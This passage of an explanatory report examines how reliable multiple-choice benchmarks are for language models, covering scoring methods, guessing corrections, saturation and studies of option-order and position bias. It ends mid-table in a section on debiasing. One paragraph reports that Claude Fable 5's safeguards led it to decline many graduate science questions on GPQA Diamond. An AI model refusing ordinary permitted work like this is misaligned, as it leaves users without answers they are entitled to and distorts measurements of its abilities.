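# How reliable are multiple-choice benchmarks as measures of what language models can do?

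## What is a multiple-choice benchmark, and how is its score produced?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare language models, the text-predicting programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each question comes with a short list of possible answers, one of which counts as correct. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks that answer. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and people choosing between models look them up on leaderboards. Most readers treat the score as a measure of something broader, such as how much a model knows about medicine or how well it reasons about physics.

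*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to the Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, which gave schools a quick measure of reading comprehension. The US Army tried the format on a large scale in 1917. Tests were slow to mark by hand until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on automatic grading, and the format then spread to college admissions, language certificates and driving-permit exams. Computer scientists at first borrowed questions from human exams and later wrote their own. MCTest, a 2013 reading test for machines, attached four-option questions to 660 children's stories (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*).

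Cheap marking is also the main reason the format took hold for language models. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), who introduced the MMLU benchmark in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, considered having models write free text but rejected the idea because such text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. With multiple choice, a short script can check ten thousand letters against an answer sheet for almost nothing, and two laboratories that mark the same letters will get the same total. The format is also useful to people who train models. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running evaluations, point out that writing, coding and mathematics tasks give less useful signal about small or half-trained models. Balepur and colleagues report that multiple-choice tasks make up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a Stanford evaluation suite,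 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

### From question to score

Gu and colleagues illustrate the format with a grade-school science question. Slightly reworded, it runs:

> Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
> A. basalt
> B. iron
> C. magma
> D. quartz

The question text is the stem. Iron is the key, the option that counts as correct. Basalt, magma and quartz are distractors, wrong options meant to catch people who half know the subject. Magma probably catches the most, since many people picture the Earth's interior as molten rock. If the distractors were cheese, wool and paper, the same stem would test almost nothing.

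Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. The evaluator has to turn those probabilities into a choice among four options. There are three common ways to do this.

First-token scoring takes the model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Hendrycks and colleagues used it on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020. Their prompt began with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, then the new stem, its lettered options and the word "Answer:". This layout, in which the model sees all the lettered options and answers with a letter, is the letter format. The evaluator compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the most probable one as the answer. With probabilities of 0.08, 0.31, 0.22 and 0.02, the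 answer is B. If B is correct, the model earns the point, just as it would if B had a probability of 0.99. First-token scoring ignores the remaining 0.37, which is on other tokens, perhaps "The" or "Iron", that could have begun a sentence.

Cloze scoring hides the list. In the cloze format the prompt contains only the stem and "Answer:". The evaluator appends each option in turn and computes how probable the model finds it as a continuation. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPT-3 team introduced this version because lettered lists are an unnatural task for a model whose only training is next-token prediction, and the team got much better performance without them. The difficulty is length. The probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every extra token shrinks it, and raw probability tends to favour short options. One repair divides the logarithm of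 the probability by the number of tokens, and another divides it by the number of characters. A third compares the option's probability with what it would have been without the question:

score = ln [ P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:") ]

Suppose the correct answer is "iron", and the model gives "magma" a probability of 0.03 and "iron" 0.02 after the question, but 0.0005 and 0.0001 after the bare word "Answer:". Raw probability selects magma, so the model is marked wrong. The third repair divides the first probability by the second, which gives 60 for magma and 200 for iron, so the model is marked right. No repair helps when an option reads "none of the above", because the model never sees the other options and the probability of that phrase therefore can't indicate whether they are false.

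In the remaining method, the model writes a response and a program searches it for a letter. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, shows the model five worked examples and searches its response for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter. If that fails, it tries a second pattern, and if neither matches, it picks an option at random. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives the model no examples and only instructs it to end with a line such as "Answer: A". The program looks for that line first and then tries eight looser patterns in sequence. If a pattern matches more than once, the program uses the last match, because a model may correct itself along the way.

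Only this method leaves room for a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Evaluators can still leave it out, as Raman and colleagues did when they told ordinary models to output only a single token. Reasoning models cannot follow such an instruction because they are trained to write a long chain of thought before every answer, so letter extraction is the practical choice for them. First-token and cloze scoring are now used mainly in work on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The choice of method can change a model's score.

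Extraction rules also have to cover responses with no identifiable answer letter. Under the random rule of Wang and colleagues, a model that never produced a readable answer would still score about 10%. Scores can also depend heavily on how refusals are handled. The testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model since superseded, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the model's safeguards led it to decline many of them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% when a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Both scores are legitimate, the first for the two models working together and the second for what Fable 5 would answer alone, but neither isolates how much science Fable 5 knows.

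### The benchmarks

Seven benchmarks account for most of the research on how far these scores can be trusted.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Options per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 15,908 | 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions in 14 disciplines | 12,032 | up to 10 (average 9.47) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 198 | 4 |
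| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in 285 subfields | 26,529 | average 9.67 |
| ARC | Grade-school science | 1,172 (Challenge test set) and 2,376 (Easy test set) | 4, occasionally 3 or 5 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene | 10,042 (validation set) | 4 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a popular misconception | 817 | varies |

Students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues reported 34.5% for untrained crowdworkers and estimated expert performance at 89.8%. By mid-2024 the leading models had clustered at 86–87%, so Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed every question that more than four of them answered correctly. They then added problems from university-level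 science sources and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options to bring each question up to ten. Human experts reviewed the questions and deleted any of these options that were actually correct, so 17% of the questions have fewer than ten.

GPQA contains 448 questions that specialists wrote to be "Google-proof". Skilled people from outside the field scored only 34%, even with full web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. *SuperGPQA* (2025) is less selective but covers more fields, including agriculture and light industry. Annotators converted many of its questions from calculation problems to multiple choice. The best model at its release, DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.82%.

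### Allowing for guesses

A program that picks letters at random gets 25% on a four-option benchmark and 10% on a ten-option one, so raw scores on the two do not start from the same zero. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answer to a fraction *p* of the questions and guesses blindly among all *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy is then A = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for *p* gives

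p = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, its corrected score is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60% with four options per question and (0.70 − 0.10)/0.90 = 66.7% with ten. The correction lowers low scores more than high ones. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU falls to about 25%, while a score of 96% on a four-option test falls by about one point. When the number of options, k, varies between questions, the guessing rate is the average of 1/k over all questions. For MMLU-Pro, this is closer to 11% than 10%.

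The formula's main weakness is that it assumes blind guessing. A model that can rule out two wrong options on every question of a four-option test, but picks at random between the other two, will get 50%. The formula turns this into 33%, as though the model could identify a third of the answers, when it can't identify any. The corrected score is therefore useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, but it is a poor estimate of how many answers a model would produce without seeing the options.

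### Where the leading models stand

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark was released. By October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, at 96.3%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 95.3%. That one-point gap is about two of the test's 198 questions, so it is little evidence that GPT-6 Astra is the better model.

The same page sets these results beside a figure of 65% for human experts. That figure comes from the full set of 448 questions, and it rises to 74% when mistakes the experts recognised in retrospect are excluded. Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, so neither figure is a human baseline for it. The models' scores are very high, but they do not show that the models outperform experts by thirty points.

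Scores this close to the maximum no longer separate the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index on 4 September, calling it saturated, and has stopped reporting MMLU-Pro altogether. In the nine evaluations that make up the November version of the index, models write code, complete office tasks or answer open questions, and none of the evaluations is multiple-choice. Artificial Analysis still runs GPQA Diamond on new releases, however, and uses a four-option descendant of MMLU to compare models across languages.

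### Reliability and construct validity

A score can be perfectly steady and still measure the wrong thing, so it helps to keep two properties apart.

A score is reliable to the extent that it stays the same when irrelevant features of the test change, such as who runs it or the order of the answer options. The research group Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on models whose developers had already published results. For Grok 4, the developer reported 87.5% and Epoch AI measured 87%, a difference well within the statistical error of about two points. The score therefore looks reliable when a different group runs the test, but the rerun doesn't show how a different option order would affect it.

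Construct validity is how far evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the intended ability. For example, Balepur and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Ozuru and colleagues, who found that people's scores on multiple-choice questions about a passage correlated with what they already knew about its subject. A well-informed reader could take such a test twice and get the same high score both times, but the score would overstate how well that reader had understood the passage. Repeating the test would not expose the problem, but giving the reader the questions without the passage might.

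## How much does the order of the options change a model's answers?

In the question about the Earth's core, iron is option B. A model that knows the answer should still choose iron if it is option D, so reordering the options is a simple test of reliability.

A model has a position bias if it prefers an option for its position or letter rather than its content. Its accuracy then rises when the correct answer is in the preferred position and falls when it is elsewhere. Reordering the options can also change a model's answers while its score stays about the same, if the model loses about as many correct answers as it gains. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option when the order changes. Options are compared by content, so a model that answers B in one order and D in another has not flipped if both letters stood for the same option, such as "iron".

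### The first measurements

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on commonsense questions, logic puzzles and three MMLU subjects. They used the correct answers to look for option orders that made each model right and orders that made it wrong. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, 97.3% in the most helpful orders and 84.2% in the least helpful ones. This 13.1-point gap between the most and least helpful orders was the smallest in the study, and the largest was 74.1 points, for InstructGPT on the same puzzles.

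Randomly reshuffling the options would change a score much less than deliberately choosing where the correct answers go. Suppose a model knows half the answers on a four-option test and picks A for the rest. It would score 100% if the correct answer were always at A and 50% if it were never there. If the correct answers are placed at random, the score will be close to 62.5% on every reshuffle. The 50-point gap shows that half the model's answers depend on the order, but it is a poor guide to how much a published score would change.

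Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, tested ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on the original MMLU and two versions with the answer options randomly shuffled. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right both in the original order and after shuffling. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% on the original MMLU to 75.3% on this measure, and Falcon-40B-Instruct fell from 54.7% to 39.8%.

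A measure like this can only go down, because it removes lucky guesses from the original score and never adds lucky guesses from the shuffled one. Guessing alone explains much of the fall. By the blind-guessing formula, a model that scores 80.3% knows 73.7% of the answers and guesses the rest. It would guess one sixteenth of the rest correctly both times, which gives 75.4% correct in both orders, almost exactly Llama's result. The same calculation gives 43.4% for Falcon, about 3.6 points above its actual result. Despite the paper's title, ordinary accuracy on the shuffled test could have stayed the same for either model.

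Besides moving the correct answer, shuffling may make a question harder to read by breaking up options listed in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Gupta and colleagues looked at some of the worst-affected subjects and found that over 95% of the questions originally listed their options in such an order.

### Moving the key through every position

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured position bias more directly. They ran the whole MMLU benchmark four times, with the correct answer to every question at A in one run, and at B, C and D in the others. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies, and would be close to zero for a model with no position bias.

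They tested eight models. The smallest was Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest included DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. All of them ran with their built-in reasoning mode switched off. Half the prompts asked for the letter directly and half asked for a chain of thought first, in each case with no solved examples or with five. The ranges on the English MMLU, in percentage points, were:

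| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Chain of thought, no examples | Chain of thought, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
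| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

With five examples and no chain of thought, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Its ordinary MMLU score would not show this drop, because the benchmark spreads correct answers evenly over the four letters. That score comes out near the average of the four runs, one for each letter.

The solved examples widened the range for some models, from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 8.6 to 19.8 for Qwen3-30B. Li and colleagues suspect that the examples introduce a bias of their own, for instance if their correct answers fall more often on some letters than on others.

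They also conclude that position bias shrinks as models grow. The smallest model is the most biased, but the trend among the others is weak. Qwen3-235B has a wider range than Qwen3-8B on both direct prompts, and so does DeepSeek-V4, which is about 200 times the size of Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V4's range in English varies from 1.5 to 8.1 points depending on the prompt, and GPT-5.2's from 2.2 to 8.1, so a single figure for a model's bias would mean little without the prompt used to measure it.

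Chain of thought has a clearer effect. It narrowed the range in 13 of the table's 16 comparisons (eight models, with and without examples), left it unchanged in one and widened it in two. Both increases were in large models, from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 without examples and from 2.2 to 8.1 for GPT-5.2 with five examples.

The language of the test mattered as well. Li and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought test without examples on translations of MMLU, using 1,425 questions per language:

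| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
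| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's range rises from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's range is only 2.6 points in Chinese but 29.5 in Arabic. Li and colleagues do not explain these differences, which follow no obvious pattern. Only DeepSeek-V4 stays below four points in every language tested. For the other models, a low range in English does not guarantee a low range in another language.

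### Telling order effects from chance

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Most services pick each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature zero the model should always produce its most probable token, but the output of commercial services can still vary. If a model chooses iron in one order and magma in the next, it might have switched to magma even if the order had stayed the same.

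The way to find out is to run the original order several times and count how many answers change anyway. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, call this a same-ordering control. They subtract one flip rate from the other:

order effect = flip rate across different orders − flip rate across repeats of the same order

Both rates need the same number of runs, since every additional run is another chance for an answer to change.

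Li and colleagues did not do a repeat run, so some of their smaller ranges may be noise. By a rough calculation, if 15% of questions switch between right and wrong from one run to the next for reasons unrelated to option order, four runs of a model with no position bias would show a range of about 0.5 points on the 14,042 English questions and about 1.5 points on the 1,425 questions in each other language. On that assumption, DeepSeek-V4's range of 1.6 points in Spanish is indistinguishable from no bias, but noise can't explain GPT-5.2's range of 20.8 points in Chinese.

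Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models that accept both text and images. For the order of options they used MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, with up to 200 questions from each. Every model saw each question in six orders, and the question counted as a flip if any of the six answers differed from the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest flip rate, at 9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 11% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 13%. The highest was 79%, for Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, a very small model. The average was 36%. (The paper's headline figure, that the best model still flips on 13.4% of trials, averages over five kinds of reordering, including the order of documents and of images.)

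Testing a question in six orders produces many more flips than testing it in two. If a model gives its usual answer nine times out of ten and one particular wrong answer otherwise, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six runs will contain at least one disagreement 47% of the time. Flip rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same number of orders.

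The control covered only two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, at temperature zero. On MMLU-Pro, the order accounted for about 51–75% of the flip rate. If 11 questions in 100 flip, roughly six to eight of them flip because of the order, and the other three to five would have flipped anyway. The other 16 models had no such control. But for the six commercial models, Paruchuri and colleagues also ran each order three times and took the majority answer, which should remove much of the randomness. The flip rates changed by no more than four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to be the main cause of the flips in those models.

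The effect of option order seems to shrink at higher temperatures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell from 5.2 percentage points at temperature zero to 1.7 at the higher settings. Part of this decline comes from how the effect is measured, because a question whose answer already changes by chance cannot be counted again when the order changes it.

*Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also found that the answers of 14 vision-language models depended on the order of the options, as well as on whether the text or the image came first. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), general-purpose models gave the same answer in all three random orders on only 55–57% of image questions, while versions with further training for the task did so on 66–80%. The share of questions they got right only in the original order was within half a percentage point of the share they got right only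 in the shuffled orders, so comparing total scores would have suggested that order made no difference.

Repeat runs are easy to add. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studied image tasks on which smaller models beat larger ones. It rechecked six of its cases with 11 reorderings of the options and, for comparison, six repeats of the original order. The smaller model kept its lead in all 17 runs, although in one case reversing the options cut the lead from 30 to 9 on the study's measure.

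### Does reasoning remove position bias?

Li and colleagues recommend chain of thought, and also describe models with extended reasoning as "nearly immune to position bias". For multiple-choice questions, their evidence is an improvement in one of the two models they reran with reasoning mode on. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy became more even across the four answer positions, though the chart showing this has no exact figures. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by only 1.5 points across positions under the same prompt without reasoning mode, so it had little room to improve, and its overall accuracy fell with the mode on.

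A broader test supports part of the claim. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test, each with five options, first in the original order and then in a shuffled one. The last two columns count questions that changed between right and wrong:

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Right only in original | Right only in shuffled |
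|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 17 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 |

No model's accuracy moved by as much as a point, and none chose some letters significantly more often than others. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ku could also show statistically that any effect on accuracy was smaller than two points, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference.

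The two small models at the bottom had nearly the same total scores after the shuffle, but 25–30% of their answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Ku attributes this to randomness, and a separate experiment supports him. He had every model answer each question five times without shuffling the options. Even then, the small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of questions, while the six larger models did so on 89–95%. The control is rough, because it used five runs and counted changes of answer, while the shuffle test used two and counted changes in correctness. Still, GPT-5 scored 97.3% on the first of its five repeats, against 98.8% in the original run, a larger difference than shuffling made to its score.

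Ku's larger models, however, scored close to the maximum. GPT-5 missed only about a dozen of 1,037 questions, which leaves few where the order could make a difference. The audit by Paruchuri and colleagues is a harder test in this respect. They ran all six commercial models with reasoning switched on, and the models still flipped on 9–23% of questions across six orders. More reasoning did not obviously help. When the researchers raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 tokens to 24,000, its flip rate on MMLU-Pro stayed at 10–11%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell unevenly from 12% to 8%, a difference of only a few questions.

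These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, because a reasoning model can be equally accurate whether the correct answer is at A, B, C or D and still change its answers to particular questions when the options move. There is fairly good evidence, at least for strong models in English, that reasoning removes the effect of the correct answer's position on overall accuracy, but it does not eliminate the changes in individual answers.

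Not all of these flips come from guessing. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between the original design of a machine-learning study and a copy with a deliberate flaw. Many chose the original in one order but not in the other. For the cases that Claude Opus 4.6 got right in only one order, a second model checked the explanations given with the correct choices and found that 92% identified the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 could evidently find the flaw, but whether it did depended on which design came first.

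In one study, reasoning increased the bias. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. They presented every pair in both orders and estimated how much a portfolio gained from being first. Asking for a chain of thought made the position effect larger in all four small models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates imply that the model would choose the first of two equally attractive portfolios 54% of the time without a chain of thought and 93% of the time with one. Chain of thought also made the models more decisive in general, but that doesn't fully account for the larger position effect.

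In Qwen3-8B, the effect also changed direction, from favouring the first portfolio to favouring the second. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because a different sample of portfolio pairs produced a preference for the second portfolio without any chain of thought.

Most of these choices have no correct answer, so the result does not carry over directly to benchmarks. A more relevant part of the study tested seven models without chain of thought. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, position decided the choice in none of 1,260 comparisons. Position decided 14% of choices when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. A benchmark question resembles the first case if the model can readily identify the correct answer, and the last if it favors two options about equally. Similarly, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka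 found in 2023 that order tended to have a larger effect on tests where the models made more mistakes. There were exceptions. For example, InstructGPT had its largest gap on the logic puzzles, although it did better on them than on most of the other tests.

If that is right, reasoning reduces order effects mainly by leaving a model undecided on fewer questions. Order effects would also be hard to detect on a nearly saturated test. GPT-5's steadiness on the law-school questions is weak evidence of how it would behave on a test where it gets a third of the answers wrong.

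## Why do models favour some positions, and can the bias be corrected?

In the letter format, a model has to pick the right option and then match it to its letter. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. A model that can identify iron as the main component of the Earth's core will still get the question wrong if it fails to match "iron" to "B". Position bias could enter at either step, which matters for correcting it because some methods act on the letters and others on the choice of option.

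### From option to letter

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Within the layers, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the answer letter from the state of the last token in the prompt.

Most of the evidence on symbol binding comes from activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts with different correct letters, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the model's answer changes to match. Suppose the correct answer, iron, is at B in the first prompt and at D in the second. If copying one component's output from the second run into the first makes the model answer D, that component carries information that determines the letter.

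*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied this method to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It used pairs of MMLU questions with different correct letters, from six subjects that the model handles well. Copying the outputs of just 45 components carried over most of the model's accuracy. Some of these components were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the correct option and raise that letter's probability. Further tests suggested that other heads, called content gatherers, attend to the text of the correct option and supply the information that the correct letter heads use.

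Smaller models in the same family could not match options to their letters. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla got 26% on MMLU, barely above chance, when it had to answer with a letter, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options instead. It also failed a task in which it only had to give the letter of an option named in the question, which required no knowledge. A model like this scores low in the letter format partly because it has trouble with the format.

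In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) copied internal states between versions of a question that differed only in the position of the correct option. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, copying the last token's state at layer 24 was enough to switch the answer, and a single attention head accounted for most of this effect. When they replaced the letters A, B, C and D with Q, Z, R and X, the model still gave some probability to the original letters partway through its layers, although none of them was in the prompt. It switched to the new letters only at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

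Models learn binding at a particular point in training. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested it with prompts such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. Every model they studied could write the colour when given no list of options. The base version of Olmo went from near chance to nearly 100% at picking the right letter between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while still doing poorly on harder benchmarks.

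Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, provide the clearest evidence that models choose an option before they choose its letter. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the winning option from a model's internal state, on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then reassigned the letters at random while leaving the options in place. Right after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. Close to the answer, they could identify the new letter but not the position.

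To find out whether the models use these signals, Wong and colleagues patched only the part of the internal state that the probes had relied on. Patching it right after the options had almost no effect on the answer, but patching it at the last token had a large effect. This is good evidence that the late signal controls the answer letter. The early signal may reflect the decision without causing it, or the model may store the decision in a form that the patch did not capture.

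None of this fully explains why a model prefers A to D. Lieberum and colleagues found heads that attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option is correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw an early preference for A in a small Qwen model, which they suggest may come from how common that token is in ordinary text. Both are plausible sources of a letter prior, a preference for a letter regardless of the option next to it. But these experiments mostly examined questions that the models got right, and Wong and colleagues did not test position bias.

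### Flip rate and positional skew

A common way to measure the bias is to count how often a model chooses each letter. With four options and the correct answers spread evenly among them, an unbiased model should choose each letter about 25% of the time. The standard deviation of the four shares measures how far the model's choices depart from an even split.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, proved that this number is the product of two others. They present each question in every rotation of its options: ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA. Each option then appears exactly once at each letter. If a model sticks to the same option throughout, its four answers fall once on A, once on B, once on C and once on D. Only questions that flip can make the totals uneven. For any letter,

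share of all answers = (1 − flip rate) × 1/4 + flip rate × share of answers to flipping questions

Subtracting 1/4 from both sides gives

share of all answers − 1/4 = flip rate × (share of answers to flipping questions − 1/4)

Every letter's deviation from 1/4 is therefore its deviation among the flipping questions, multiplied by the flip rate. The same must hold for the standard deviations. The standard deviation among the flipping questions is the positional skew, so

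pooled standard deviation = flip rate × positional skew

Here "pooled" means that the calculation combines the answers to all questions in all rotations. Neither factor requires knowing the correct answers.

Suppose two models each take a test of 1,000 four-option questions, with the options in all four rotations, giving 4,000 answers per model. Model X's choice of option changes with the rotation on 200 questions, and on those it always answers A. Model Y's choice changes on 600 questions, and on those it answers A half the time and splits the rest evenly among B, C and D.

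| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to stable questions, per letter | 800 | 400 |
| Answers to flipping questions: A / each other letter | 800 / 0 | 1,200 / 400 |
| All answers: A / each other letter | 1,600 / 800 | 1,600 / 800 |
| Flip rate | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Positional skew | 0.433 | 0.144 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 0.087 | 0.087 |

Among the questions where model X's answer flips, the letters' shares are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the skew is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4] = 0.433. For model Y, the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives a skew of 0.144. Both models have the same letter totals, but the order of the options affects three times as many of model Y's answers as model X's.

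Moving all the correct answers to one letter would not reliably distinguish the models either. Model X would gain 200 correct answers if the correct option were always A and none from those questions if it were always B, a range of 20 percentage points. If model Y's correct answers are a random selection of the options, its expected range is 0.6 × (1/2 − 1/6), which is also 20 points.

Real models show the same ambiguity. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, using first-token scoring. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on a test of physical common sense had nearly the same pooled standard deviation as a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on logic puzzles. However, the Qwen model flipped rarely with a strong lean, while the Llama model flipped often with a weak one.

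The two factors also seem to have different origins. The flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, compared with −0.33 for the skew. Part of the flip rate's correlation is arithmetic, because every question on which a model flips produces at least one wrong answer. A model that averages 95% over four rotations can therefore flip on at most 20% of questions. But the correlation was still −0.88 among four-option tests where accuracy was too low for this limit to matter. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two most probable options had similar probabilities, which fits the idea that order matters most when a model is uncertain.

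The skew reflects each model's prior preference for certain answer letters. Ok and colleagues estimated this prior on 5% of the questions and found that, among the other 95%, the answers that flipped leaned strongly towards the letters the model favoured.

The formula requires a balanced set of orders. When Ok and colleagues used four random orders instead, the product was typically off by about a sixth. Even balanced rotations miss some flips. On tests they ran in all 24 possible orders, the average flip rate was 38% over the four rotations and 47% over all 24. A question that looks stable may therefore still flip in an order that wasn't tested.

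### Dividing out the letter prior

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, introduced a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability of a letter combines a preference for the letter with a preference for the option next to it:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × P(option at that letter)

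PriDe runs the model on a small sample of questions, rotating the options so that each appears next to every letter once. For each letter, it averages the logarithm of the probability over the rotations. The options contribute equally to each average, so any difference between the letters is the prior. PriDe then averages the priors over the sample. On each of the other questions, it runs the model once and divides each letter's probability by that letter's average prior.

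PriDe adds little computation. With four options and a 5% sample, it averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 runs per question, compared with four for running every rotation. It doesn't need to know the correct answers, but it does need the model's probabilities.

An example from Ok and colleagues shows what the method can and can't do. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, saw the question "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. It answered A in all four rotations and was right only when heat was at A. In the other three, heat came second. Suppose the estimated prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter (these figures are illustrative). Dividing by the prior gives:

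| Option at A | Probability of A | Probability of heat | A after correction | Heat after correction |
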